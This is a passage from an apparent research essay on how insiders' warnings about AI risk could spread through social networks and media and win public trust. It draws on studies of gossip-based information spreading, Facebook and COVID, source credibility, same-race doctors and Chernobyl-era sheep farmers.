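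Homophily does not always hinder learning. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), people learn about a risky choice by watching what happens to others who make it. Homophily can help a group learn when each member observes many people. When members observe few people, and few of those take the risk, more homophily leaves the group with even less information, and everyone in it settles on the safe choice. Neither case fits unreleased AI models well, because hardly anyone outside the labs can watch what those models do.

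### Tests in villages and on Facebook

Field experiments show that it matters a great deal who hears news first. For *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran a raffle in 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Anyone who made a free call won cash or a mobile phone. The researchers told only three or five households in each village and encouraged them to spread the word. They chose these households at random in a third of the villages, and chose respected elders in another third. In the rest they chose "gossips", people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

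Villages where the researchers told gossips made 11.7 calls on average, compared with 8.1 where they told randomly chosen households and 6.9 where they told elders. The difference between gossips and random households could easily have been chance (p = 0.19), since a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if gossips made no difference. But some of the randomly chosen households included a gossip. Villages where the researchers had told at least one gossip made 65 percent more calls than villages where they had told none, a difference much less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.04).

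Elders may have thought the raffle too frivolous to mention, so the researchers tested a more serious message. In 521 villages in the state of Haryana, they recruited six people per village to spread reminders about monthly vaccination camps. An average of 23 children came to each camp where the six were gossips, compared with 18 where the researchers had picked households at random. That is 27 percent more, though the paper's abstract gives the increase as 22 percent. In other villages, they recruited people whom their neighbours trusted for advice. Attendance there was somewhat higher than with random households and somewhat lower than with gossips, but the differences were too small to be sure of.

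Being well connected therefore seems to matter at least as much as being respected for spreading news. If that holds for AI, a warning might travel further through a talkative hairdresser than through a professor. But the experiments tested whether news spread, and did little to test whether people believed it. An earlier version of *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that the raffle was designed so that people could enter without trusting whoever told them about it. It also noted that the communities had only about a thousand people, and that villagers' skill at naming good spreaders might not carry over to much larger populations. In their earlier work on small loans, the researchers could not rule out that networks had spread only awareness of the loans, with friends' endorsement playing no part.

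The best evidence that friends change beliefs comes from the pandemic. *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook data on about 7 million Americans a week who had agreed to share their location. It compared people in the same zip code whose friends lived in different parts of the country. Before the pandemic, people with many friends in the places that COVID-19 would hit first moved around as much as their neighbours. By early April 2020, they stayed at home on close to 35 percent of days, and the others on less than 32 percent.

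By June the hotspots had moved from New York and Seattle to Oklahoma, Texas and Arizona, and people with friends in the new hotspots cut back most. Although this was not an experiment, it is fairly strong evidence that the friends made the difference. People with friends in New York or Seattle might have been more cautious anyway, perhaps because of their politics, but any explanation other than the friends would need a different hidden cause for each month's pattern.

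Friends' exposure to outbreaks also changed what people said. Among users who posted for or against social distancing, the share of posts against it was 1.3 percentage points lower when friends' exposure doubled, from an average of 36 percent. People whose friends had twice the exposure were also 7.5 percent less likely to belong to a Facebook group that campaigned to reopen the economy. COVID-19 was constantly in the news, so friends were probably not telling people anything new. The same facts seem to have carried more weight when they came from a friend.

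A person's 25 closest friends had nearly three times the effect of the next 25, and friends ranked below 50 had no clear effect. So although acquaintances are good at bringing news, close friends seem to be better at getting people to act on it. This limits insiders' influence, because few Americans have an insider as a close friend. If each of 20,900 insiders is among the 25 closest friends of 25 different Americans, only about 520,000 people, or 0.15 percent of the population, have an insider that close. The true figure must be lower, because insiders are friends with one another.

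Warnings about other AI risks, such as job loss and fraud, do not depend on insiders in this way, because they can gain support through friends and family as the harms occur. Someone whose brother has lost work to a chatbot, or whose mother has sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice, has the sort of evidence that people with friends in New York had about Covid in March 2020. A warning that a future model might escape human control cannot yet spread this way, because no one has been harmed by such an escape.

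### What media add

Mass media let insiders reach the public without a chain of personal ties, but the attention runs one way. A lab's chief executive can speak to 50 million people on television without hearing from any of them. Golub and Jackson's result that a person's influence equals their share of ties assumes that ties run both ways, so it does not apply here. Media can give insiders far more influence than their numbers would, and can do the same for anyone who tells the public that the insiders are exaggerating.

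Social media let people add friends who resemble them, which increases the number of ties and homophily. Golub and Jackson noted that news would then travel faster while opinions would converge more slowly. Most of the country might well hear about an AI incident within hours and still be arguing about what it meant a year later.

People can also get confirmation from distant contacts online. *Complex contagions* (2022) describes "virtual" wide bridges on sites such as Facebook, where many ties between distant groups let people reinforce one another much as neighbours do. A teacher in Ohio who sees several colleagues in other states take an AI warning seriously gets support that a single contact could not give.

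But those colleagues may all be repeating the same post. Ten friends who share one researcher's resignation letter feel like ten sources, but they provide only one person's evidence. Separate warnings from people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be much better evidence, unless those people had simply persuaded one another. Neither thresholds nor averaging distinguishes repeated warnings from independent ones, and people scrolling on a phone may not either.

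Telling more people is not always better, even when everyone trusts the source. In 2016 the Indian government withdrew its largest banknotes, and the rules for exchanging them were confusing. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues varied how villages received the official rules. *When Less is More* reports, from both theory and experiment, that telling everyone may not work better than telling a few people when listeners need to ask questions to understand the information. AI risk is at least as confusing as a banknote exchange. Someone watching a television segment can't ask it why anyone would build something they think is dangerous, but a well-informed friend might be able to explain.

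### When listeners distrust the speaker

All of these models fail when people distrust a speaker enough to move away from what the speaker claims. In the averaging model, the lowest weight a listener can give an insider is zero, which means ignoring the warning. But some listeners may conclude that if an AI company wants them to be afraid, there is less to fear. Granovetter set such cases aside in a footnote, limiting the paper to positive ties to keep the argument simple.

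Suppose the public in the two-group example gives insiders a negative weight of −0.01 and its own view a weight of 1.01, so that the weights still add up to 1. In the first round, the public's estimate falls from 5 percent to 4.45 percent, and further warnings push it lower. If insiders keep giving the public a weight of 0.1, the two groups still end up agreeing, but on an impossible estimate of about −1 percent. A realistic model would have to make distrust weaken as beliefs became extreme, or let people stop listening altogether.

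Giving each speaker a single weight is also too crude. The September polls suggest that many Americans distrust AI companies' leaders but don't dismiss their warnings as a stunt. Such a person might give a chief executive a lot of weight on the claim "our product could be dangerous" and almost none on "our product is safe", depending on what the executive stands to gain from each claim.

Network ties may still affect people's initial level of distrust. Granovetter proposed that people trust a leader largely when someone they know can vouch for that leader from personal knowledge and, if necessary, intercede on their behalf. He used this to suggest why Boston's West End, an Italian neighbourhood full of close friendships, failed to organise against the redevelopment that destroyed it. If the neighbourhood consisted of tight cliques with few ties between them, most residents would have known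 nobody who could vouch for a would-be leader. He also thought their distrust would be partly rational, because leaders have little reason to answer to people they have no connection to. The same reasoning applies to a frontier lab. Most Americans know nobody who can vouch for its chief executive's honesty, or who could complain to the executive for them if that assurance proved wrong.

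## How people judge a source unlike themselves

When nobody can vouch for an AI insider, a listener has to judge the insider by job title, manner of speaking and a guess at what the insider wants. These judgements cover competence, honesty and goodwill, the three parts of source credibility.

### Respected more than liked

Social distance should matter least when people judge competence, because strangers can see the evidence. People can tell that ChatGPT works without knowing an OpenAI engineer. Integrity and goodwill are harder to judge from a distance. Colleagues can learn whether someone is honest by watching what they do when a lie would be convenient, but strangers have to guess.

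Surveys about scientists show a gap of this kind. *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (Marques, Mede and colleagues, 2025) describes a poll of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust was fairly high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. But while 78 percent thought scientists were qualified, only 57 percent thought they were honest, 56 percent that they cared about people's wellbeing, and 42 percent that they paid attention to other people's views.

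Fiske and Dupree argued in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences* (2014) that people decide whether a speaker is on their side before they decide whether the speaker is competent. When Americans rated common jobs, they put scientists near engineers, lawyers and chief executives, whom they respect but don't find warm. This puts frontier labs at a disadvantage, because their spokespeople are mostly scientists, engineers and chief executives. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, Fiske said people accept that scientists have the knowledge, but "Our intentions are not necessarily trusted." Many suspect scientists of wanting more research money, wanting to hurt corporations or showing off.

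Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, points out that a person may see no reason to trust a scientist without actively distrusting that scientist. Social distance alone seems more likely to leave people without an opinion of AI insiders than to make them distrust insiders, since someone who has never met an insider has little evidence either way. People need a reason to distrust an insider, such as a belief that the insider's company profits from fear.

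A source can also show goodwill without any tie to the audience. In *Communicating trust and trustworthiness through scientists' biographies*, researchers varied how much goodwill came across in short biographies of scientists who worked on crop genetics and biotechnology. This changed how kind and honest readers thought the scientists were, and how willing readers were to trust them. So people seem to infer honesty partly from goodwill, and a short biography can be enough to affect both judgments.

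### Measuring how distant science feels

The psychological distance questionnaire that Rutjens describes has 16 statements, four for each kind of distance. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its developers tested it in six studies with 1,630 people in Britain and the United States. In two of the British studies, with 286 and 311 people, they checked whether it predicted who rejected the scientific view on five topics, after allowing for age, education, politics, religion, belief in conspiracies and knowledge of science.

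| Kind of distance | Sample statement | Subjects where it helped to predict rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Social | "It would be difficult for me to meet with a scientist" | Genetically modified (GM) food, human gene editing |
| Spatial | "Very few scientists live or work in my town" | None consistently |
| Temporal | "Science is mainly focused on the distant future" | Evolution, and climate change in one study |
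| Hypothetical | "Science provides accurate information about the world we live in" (agreeing means feeling close) | All five, including vaccination |

The overall distance score predicted rejection of all five. Each extra point of distance was associated with 0.2 to 0.5 points more rejection on a seven-point scale. Most of this came from the hypothetical part of the score, which is also the least surprising part, since a person who denies that science provides accurate information would be unlikely to accept what scientists say about vaccines.

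The social part of the questionnaire is the most relevant here, but it added little to the predictions. Each additional point on it was associated with about 0.1 points more rejection of GM food and gene editing, and with almost no more rejection of climate change, vaccination or evolution. Even the GM food result is uncertain, because in a Swedish study that Rutjens counts as a replication, the questionnaire improved predictions only for climate change and vaccines, not GM food.

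Social distance predicted rejection of the scientific view of GM food, which people who reject that view consider more dangerous than scientists do. It did not predict rejection of climate science, where those who disagree see less danger than scientists do. If AI worked the same way, people who felt far from insiders would be more likely than others to discount a lab's claim that its model was safe, but no more likely to discount a warning. Vaccines are an exception to this pattern, because scientists also offer reassurance about them, yet social distance did not predict rejection of vaccines.

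Eight to ten months after the British studies, the researchers asked 436 of the same people about Covid vaccination. Each extra point of overall distance went with about 45 percent lower odds of being fully vaccinated, mainly because of the hypothetical part of the score. Vaccinated people who felt more socially distant from scientists also recalled more hesitation.

### Bringing science closer

*Psychological Distance to Science Affects Science Evaluations* (Većkalov, Zarzeczna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feeling distant from science makes people reject it. A questionnaire cannot show this, because rejecting science could also make it feel distant. The researchers instead tried to change how distant science felt, in four experiments with 4,511 people in Britain. Participants answered questions about GM food or nanotechnology, and about a week later read an article of around 150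 words. The close version described scientists in the UK who were sure of their results, which were already in use, and were happy to discuss them with the public. The distant version described scientists in Japan who hoped their work would be widely used by 2040 and discussed it with other scientists. Participants then answered questions about the science again.

Rutjens calls the texts advertisements and reports better attitudes "one week later". The original paper describes them as news articles, and participants first reported their attitudes a week before reading them, so that they would be less likely to repeat their earlier answers. The experiments therefore show an immediate effect, and nobody measured whether it lasted.

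In the first experiment, with 1,032 people, those who read the close article about GM food had more positive attitudes than those who read the distant one (by 0.20 standard deviations) and found the research more credible (by 0.24). For nanotechnology, neither difference was statistically significant. Scepticism about both subjects fell among people who read the close version and hardly changed among those who read the distant one. The researchers suggest that the distant version had little effect because these subjects already felt remote.

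In the second experiment, with 1,319 people, readers of the close article again had better attitudes to GM food (4.46 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but credibility did not clearly differ. The fourth, with 1,189 people, showed no significant effect on attitudes, credibility or scepticism. When the researchers combined these three experiments, the close article improved attitudes by 0.14 standard deviations and credibility by 0.09, and reduced scepticism by 0.08. An effect of 0.09 means that the average reader of the close article found the research more credible than about 54 percent of readers of the distant one did.

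The articles' tone may explain part of this small effect. In the first experiment, readers thought the close GM article's author wanted to present the science more favourably, and this difference in perceived intent (0.38 standard deviations) was larger than the difference in their own attitudes.

The experiments are also a weak test of social distance, because the only social difference between the articles was whether scientists talked to the public or to one another. The close article made GM food feel more relevant to readers' own lives, which the researchers think is why it improved attitudes. An article that made a dangerous AI model feel more relevant might increase worry instead.

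AlphaGalileo's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* reports that short interventions failed to raise conservatives' trust in scientists in the United States. Trials in which people get health advice from someone who resembles them are a stronger test than any article, because they change the messenger as well as the message.

### What likeness is worth

Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, tested more directly whether likeness matters. In their survey experiment, 1,120 Americans each made ten choices between pairs of invented experts. Some chose whose vaccine advice to follow, and others chose a family doctor. The experts varied at random in experience, sex, race, religiosity, rural or urban upbringing, class background and type of university.

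Experience mattered far more than any single similarity. Respondents were nearly 25 percentage points more likely to choose an experienced expert than an inexperienced one. Sharing the respondent's race raised an expert's chances by about 9.5 points, religiosity by 7.5, sex by 4.5, and a rural or urban upbringing by 3. Each match added about 4 points on average, so matching a respondent in all six respects helped an expert about as much as experience did.

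Similarity in class and education made no meaningful difference. This is slightly encouraging for AI insiders, because high pay and advanced degrees are two of the most obvious ways they differ from the public. But the experiment compared scientists who had all been to university, and did not test how a warehouse worker sees someone with a salary of a million dollars.

Likeness mattered most to groups that are scarce among scientists. Women, Black and Hispanic people, people from rural areas and people from lower-class backgrounds preferred experts like themselves, while men, white people and city dwellers were mostly indifferent. White men make up about two-thirds of American scientists, and 92 percent of scientists come from outside rural areas, according to the University of Rochester's *When people see themselves in science, they trust it more*. People in well-represented groups may be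 indifferent because they have never had to wonder whether scientists were like them.

Druckman and colleagues also found that members of less trusting groups thought scientists like themselves had more goodwill and, in most cases, more integrity, the qualities that social distance should affect most. As respondents saw more experts who matched them, their general trust in scientists rose, especially among women, Black people and religious people, but their trust in pharmaceutical companies did not. If the same is true of AI, a frontier lab that chose spokespeople who resembled its audience might increase trust in those spokespeople but not in the company.

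Other evidence suggests that likeness matters less. *Public perception of scientists* reports an experiment in which a scientist's sex and race had little or no effect on trust. Respondents trusted natural scientists more than economists, by 3 to 11 points, and trusted politically independent scientists more than partisan ones. The two experiments may be compatible. If Black respondents prefer Black scientists and white respondents have no preference, the average preference will be small.

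The 68-country survey is harder to reconcile with the idea that people trust sources like themselves. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* found that women and religious people trusted scientists slightly more than men and non-religious people did, the reverse of the American pattern. Women are not overrepresented in science worldwide, so their higher trust probably came from something other than seeing themselves in it. City dwellers, richer people and more educated people also trusted scientists more, as likeness would predict, but the differences were small. The survey ended in August 2023, and *Enhancing Trust in Science* (Chan, 2025) reports that trust in science in the United States has fallen since early 2025.

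### Knowing more about the experts

People who know more about experts' work trust them more. In Pew Research Center's *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts*, 63 percent of those who knew a lot about dietitians' work thought dietitians gave fair and accurate information all or most of the time, compared with 27 percent of those who knew nothing about it. Americans also trusted dietitians more than nutrition researchers, and doctors more than medical researchers. For example, 57 percent thought doctors usually cared about their patients' interests, while 35 percent thought medical researchers usually cared about the public's.

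Doctors' higher ratings don't show that contact creates trust, even though 65 percent of Americans knew about doctors through personal contact and only 16 percent knew about nutrition researchers that way. People who already trust dietitians are more likely to visit one, and those who had a bad experience may not go back. Education could also make people both better informed and more trusting. Doctors' advantage over researchers may come mostly from their duty to a particular patient, which researchers don't have. Environmental health specialists, who also give practical advice, got about the same ratings as environmental researchers.

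Familiarity with scientists' work made less difference to the doubts that matter most in arguments about AI: whether scientists disclose conflicts of interest, admit mistakes and face consequences for misconduct. For each of the six groups in the survey, no more than 19 percent of Americans thought the group was usually open about conflicts of interest with industry. Someone who knows what a safety researcher at Anthropic does could still wonder whether the researcher's shares affect what they say.

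### Shared values

People may distrust someone unlike themselves because they expect that person to want different things. In 2000, the psychologists Michael Siegrist, George Cvetkovich and Claudia Roth tested this idea with pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweeteners. People who thought the managers of a technology shared their values trusted those managers more, and people with more trust saw greater benefits and smaller risks. The explanation did not involve network distance, so someone could trust a regulator they had never met if the regulator seemed to care about the same things.

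This was a survey, so people might also have assumed that the managers shared their values because they already liked the technology. In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman ran an experiment that avoids part of this problem. They showed 1,500 Americans invented authors with impressive qualifications, and varied whether each author described a risk as high or low. When an author warned that climate change was a serious danger, 88 percent of people with an egalitarian, communal outlook agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 percent of those with a hierarchical, individualist outlook. When the author played down the danger, the hierarchical individualists were more likely to agree than the egalitarian group.

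The photograph and qualifications were the same in both cases, so neither likeness nor competence can explain the reversal. People judged the expert by the expert's conclusion. Perceived competence, which social distance should hardly affect, depended heavily on values.

*Explaining polarized trust in scientists (2024)* applies a similar idea to scientists as a group, and proposes that people trust scientists more when they think scientists share their politics. Marques and colleagues found that people also trusted scientists less if they thought scientists' research priorities differed from theirs. For example, respondents thought scientists gave defence technology more priority than it deserved. Someone who thinks AI companies should be curing diseases, but believes they are building weapons or replacing workers, could distrust insiders for the same reason.

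### Statements against interest

The classic evidence on statements against interest comes from a 1966 study in which the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal did not persuade readers when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. Readers could see that he had nothing to gain, so they didn't need to like or resemble him to be persuaded.

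In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained why speakers are more persuasive when they say something unexpected. Listeners predict what a speaker will say from the speaker's background and audience. If the speaker says something else, listeners conclude that the evidence must have been strong enough to overcome the speaker's bias.

A made-up example shows how much motive could matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and then an insider warns that it is. How far the estimate should rise depends on how many times likelier the insider would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. The listener multiplies the starting odds of danger, 0.25 (20 to 80), by that ratio.

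| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Equally likely to be either | 70% | 32.5% | 35% |

A warning raises the estimate from 20 to 71 percent if the person giving it loses by doing so, but hardly changes it if they gain. If an insider who would lose by warning stays silent or offers reassurance, the estimate falls only to 12 percent.

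The bottom row describes most of the public's position with AI insiders. The criminal's interests were obvious, but it is unclear whether a warning from a frontier lab drives away customers or attracts investors. Network distance could matter here by leaving people unable to tell which kind of speaker they are hearing. A woman whose brother works at the lab may know that he risked his job by speaking up, and then her estimate should rise from 35 percent to 71 percent. But knowing an insider can also make someone believe a warning less. If she knows instead that he owns many shares and loves attention, her estimate should fall to 27 percent.

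### Telling distance from values and motive

*'Follow the science'* (Seyd, Hamm and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of whether social distance or values matter more. In February 2022 the researchers surveyed 1,501 people in Britain and 1,499 in the United States. About half of each group chose repeatedly between two invented scientists advising the government on Covid, and the rest chose between politicians. The researchers varied eight features of the scientists at once, so they could compare how much each mattered.

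Doing high-quality rather than low-quality work raised the chance that people would trust a scientist by 27 percentage points. Refusing to adjust scientific findings to suit politicians added about 21. Being in touch with everyday life and "people like yourself" added 14, slightly more than being very concerned about ordinary people (13), admitting when evidence contradicted earlier claims (12) or publishing all the data (10). So perceived distance had an effect of its own, about half the size of competence. But a scientist can be in touch with people without being like them, as a wealthy doctor can be with poor patients.

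Seyd and colleagues tested values separately. They asked people to place themselves, and then scientists, on scales that set reducing infections against protecting the economy or personal freedom. People whose views on lockdowns were far from those they attributed to scientists did not trust scientists any less, after allowing for other factors. People did trust politicians less when they disagreed with them. At least for scientists, this counts against the idea that distance is only a sign of different values. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers varied scientists' closeness to the public by experiment while they only asked about values, and only on one issue.

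It is also unclear whether the public would treat AI insiders as scientists or as politicians. A researcher who publishes test results looks like a scientist, but a chief executive who lobbies against regulation looks more like a politician. Even among scientists, Seyd cites evidence that people trust those at private companies less than those at universities. Opinion polls can measure how people rate AI researchers and AI executives in particular.

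An experiment would separate these explanations better by reversing the message than by giving the speaker more traits. It could present the same insider to everyone, but have the insider warn half of the participants about a model and reassure the other half. If distance matters, people who feel unlike the insider should discount both messages. If values matter, a person's belief should depend on whether the message fits their outlook, as it did with Kahan's climate experts. If motive matters, belief should depend on which message appears to go against the insider's interests.

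The experiment would also need to vary the insider's background and what the insider stands to gain, because people may assume that someone unlike them has different motives. If likeness stopped mattering once participants knew the insider's stake, they would have been using distance to judge motive, whereas if it still mattered, they would be giving weight to likeness itself. The classic studies of values and motive each found that reversing the message changed the source's credibility. The distance experiments used only favourable accounts of a technology, so they cannot show whether people also discount a warning because its source seems distant.

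## What vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food show

Experiments with invented experts measure what people think of a speaker. Health researchers have gone further by having different messengers give the same advice and counting how many people act on it. Researchers have run few trials of this kind on nuclear power or genetically modified (GM) food, but in both cases experts spent years reassuring a public that doubted them.

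### Doctors of the same race

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, tested whether Black men accept more preventive care from Black doctors. They recruited men at 19 barbershops and two flea markets in and around Oakland, California, and offered them free check-ups at their Saturday clinic. A computer randomly assigned each of the 637 men who completed the study to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black and eight white or Asian American.

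Each man made his choices twice. First, he saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and chose which of four screenings he wanted and whether he wanted a flu shot. The doctor's race made no clear difference at this stage. Then he met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept everything on offer, and he could change his choices. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor took about 71 percent of the four screenings, compared with 53 percent for the other men.

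| Service | Chose it after seeing a non-Black doctor's photo | Took it after meeting a non-Black doctor | Extra take-up after meeting a Black doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | 72% | 11 points |
| Body mass index | 50% | 60% | 16 points |
| Diabetes (finger prick) | 37% | 42% | 20 points |
| Cholesterol (finger prick) | 35% | 36% | 26 points |
| Flu shot (men offered no payment for it) | 20% | 18% | 10 points |

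Non-Black doctors persuaded many men to have their blood pressure taken, but few to have a blood test. The Black doctors' advantage was largest for the two blood tests, which probably require more trust from the patient.

The men rated both groups of doctors equally highly, so dislike does not explain the gap. Better conversation might explain it, since men with a Black doctor were 10 percentage points more likely to bring up matters unrelated to the tests. Sharing the doctor's age or level of education made no difference, which fits Druckman and colleagues' finding that matching class and education hardly matters. However, the Oakland researchers did not randomize whether men and doctors matched on age or education.

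The study's main weakness is that it had only 14 doctors, so the six Black doctors might have been more persuasive than the other eight by chance. The researchers recalculated the result for all 3,003 ways of picking six doctors out of 14, and only 3.6 percent gave a larger gap in screenings. For blood pressure alone the figure was 25 percent, so that result could easily be due to chance. The Black doctors were also more used to treating Black men, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of race.

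Both kinds of doctor were strangers to the men, so the trial tested perceived distance but not network distance. Having a doctor of the same race made no difference when the men had seen only his photograph, but it made a large difference once they talked with him. Druckman and colleagues' respondents did prefer experts of their own race on paper, but they were choosing between two experts. A man offered only one doctor may not turn him down because of his race but may still tell him less. Most people will only ever see AI insiders on a screen, where they cannot raise their own concerns.

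### Advice on a screen

Alsan, Stanford and colleagues randomly assigned 14,267 Black and Latino adults in the United States to different versions of three short videos about Covid (*Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*). Doctors read the scripts, and half of the viewers saw doctors of their own race or ethnicity. Afterwards, 80 percent of viewers answered every question about symptoms and prevention correctly, compared with 73 percent of a group who answered the questions before watching.

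The doctors' race made no difference to what people learned. Black viewers who saw Black doctors asked for slightly more information, 3.6 web links out of ten instead of 3.3, but Latino viewers showed no such effect. For some viewers, one of the messages came from Deborah Birx, who led the White House's coronavirus task force. Black viewers rated her lower than the study's doctors but learned just as much from her.

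A second trial did not find even the small effect on curiosity. *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues, 2021) studied 18,223 Black and white adults without college degrees. The videos again improved knowledge, and raised the price people would pay for good masks from $14.07 to $14.58. Videos by Black and white doctors worked equally well for both groups.

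Unlike these trials, which measured survey answers, *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) measured what people did. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, doctors and nurses filmed 20-second videos on their phones asking people to stay at home. The researchers paid Facebook to show the videos to nearly 12 million users before Thanksgiving and over 23 million before Christmas, and randomly chose which counties and zip codes got heavy coverage.

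In the three days before each holiday, people in the heavily covered counties cut their travel by about one percentage point more than people elsewhere, but they were just as likely to leave home on the holiday itself. Zip codes that got the advertisements recorded 3.5 percent fewer infections over the two weeks starting five days after the holiday. The effects did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic counties, although the researchers dropped 60 very rural, strongly Republican counties before Christmas because they feared a backlash. These effects are tiny for any one person, but they show that strangers on a screen can change how a large population behaves.

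### The man without the white coat

A messenger with less authority can be more effective at encouraging vaccination. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) had actors record a 40-second message recommending the flu shot. Each actor wore a white coat and stethoscope in one version and a plain short-sleeved shirt in another. The trial covered 2,893 men without a college education who had not yet had that season's shot, and the researchers designed the comparison between outfits for the Black men among them.

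Viewers rated the man in the shirt 0.54 standard deviations lower as a qualified and trustworthy source of medical advice. Yet they remembered more of what he told them, and their willingness to have a Covid vaccine was 8.8 percentage points higher. Weeks later, they were 15 points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had had the flu shot, though this figure is uncertain because so many men had dropped out by then. The gains were largest among men who had never had a flu shot.

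The men trusted the doctor more but took the other man's advice, so polls about trust may not predict whose advice people will follow. If the same holds for AI, a mechanic who repeats an insider's warning could persuade his friends better than the insider would, even if they think the insider knows more.

In another trial, a recommendation from patients' own clinicians had no visible effect on vaccination. Sumar, Blue and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of adding physician recommendation in digitally-enabled outreach for COVID-19 vaccination*, texted 1,650 patients of community clinics in Phoenix, Arizona. One group was invited to book a Covid vaccination. A second got the same invitation with a recommendation from their clinician, and a third could also text back and forth with clinic staff. After 90 days, 11.3 percent of the first group, 11.6 percent of the second and 8.5 percent of the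 third had received a first dose.

The first group had only 150 people, so the comparison between the first two groups has a margin of error of almost six points and could have missed a real gain of three or four. Also, people may not feel that a recommendation in a mass text message comes from the doctor.

### What most doctors think

In the Czech Republic, a message with no individual messenger had a lasting effect on Covid vaccination. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, first surveyed doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor must join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89 percent trusted the approved Covid vaccines. The researchers then asked 2,101 adults, broadly representative of the population, to guess that figure. The average guess was 61 percent and the most common was 50 percent.

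In March 2021 the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers, and showed the other half nothing about the survey. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, the people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had one, and the gap remained at the end of November. Estimates of the gap range from 3.5 to 4.4 points, depending on which differences between the two groups the researchers adjusted for. Since 70 to 75 percent of the other group got vaccinated, the charts cut the share of people left unvaccinated by roughly a seventh.

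Participants might have lied about being vaccinated to please the researchers, so a second polling company asked the same panel again, and the researchers requested details from participants' official vaccination certificates. They found almost no false reports. The effect came mainly from people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines and had not planned to get vaccinated.

It is less clear how the charts worked. Two weeks after seeing them, people's estimates of doctors' trust were only 5 points higher than the other group's, although the average person had started 28 points too low. Most people had evidently forgotten or discounted the figure. Yet vaccination rose by nearly as many points as belief did, a large effect for such a small change in belief. Perhaps a few people changed their minds completely, or the charts reassured people in some way that the question about doctors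 did not measure.

Other experiments with such messages have had mixed results. In an American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, learning that doctors agreed improved people's attitudes to vaccines, but the sample was small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports studies from December 2021 in which people who perceived more agreement among scientists supported vaccination more, but it found no evidence that the perception caused the support. By then, people still refusing the vaccine had turned it down for months, so they may have been harder to persuade than Czechs were in March.

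The Czech result shows that people will act on the views of thousands of experts they have never met. But nearly everyone has met a doctor, and doctors have treated most people's parents and children. People who saw the charts could draw on trust in doctors that personal contact had already built, whereas the public has no such trust in AI insiders.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The experts in the health trials were right, but experts in the hills of northern England in 1986 were publicly wrong about something their audience understood well.

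The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. According to *The Golem at Large*, its radioactive cloud travelled 4,000 kilometres with almost no rain until it reached Britain, where storms six days after the accident washed some of it onto the uplands. A minister told the public that there was no risk to health. Then in June the government barred farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering sheep. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* reports that the first restrictions covered nearly 9,800 farms and 4.3 million sheep, almost half of the sheep in Wales.

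Officials expected the ban to last three weeks. Lambs excrete radioactive caesium, and the amount in their bodies halves about every 12 days. In three weeks it should fall by 70 percent, so even a lamb at three times the permitted level would pass. This estimate holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Scientists thought it would, because caesium sticks to clay and grass roots cannot then take it up.

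But the research behind this assumption came from lowland clay soils. The fells have acid, peaty soil in which caesium stays mobile, so new grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the grass. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Bell and Shaw (2005), in *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, reported that problems remained in the British uplands some 17 years after the fallout. The last restrictions ended only in 2012.

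The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers in the Lake District of Cumbria, England, during these years. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes how the advice they got often made no sense on a hill farm. The farmers sell most of their lambs in late summer and autumn because the valley fields cannot feed them through the winter. Officials advised keeping sheep in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner, but the farmers knew this would strip the fields they depended on for the rest of the year. Another suggestion was to feed the sheep straw, which hill sheep will not eat.

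Scientists also wanted to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would bind the caesium, so they fenced sheep into plots that had received different amounts of the mineral. Farmers warned that the results would mean little because fell sheep are used to open ground and would lose condition in a pen. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment.

Farmers also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One told Wynne that 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test one day, and the official retested them and got the number down to three. The counter had to stay pressed against an animal that wouldn't keep still. Public statements left out this uncertainty and were as confident after the three-week forecast failed as before it.

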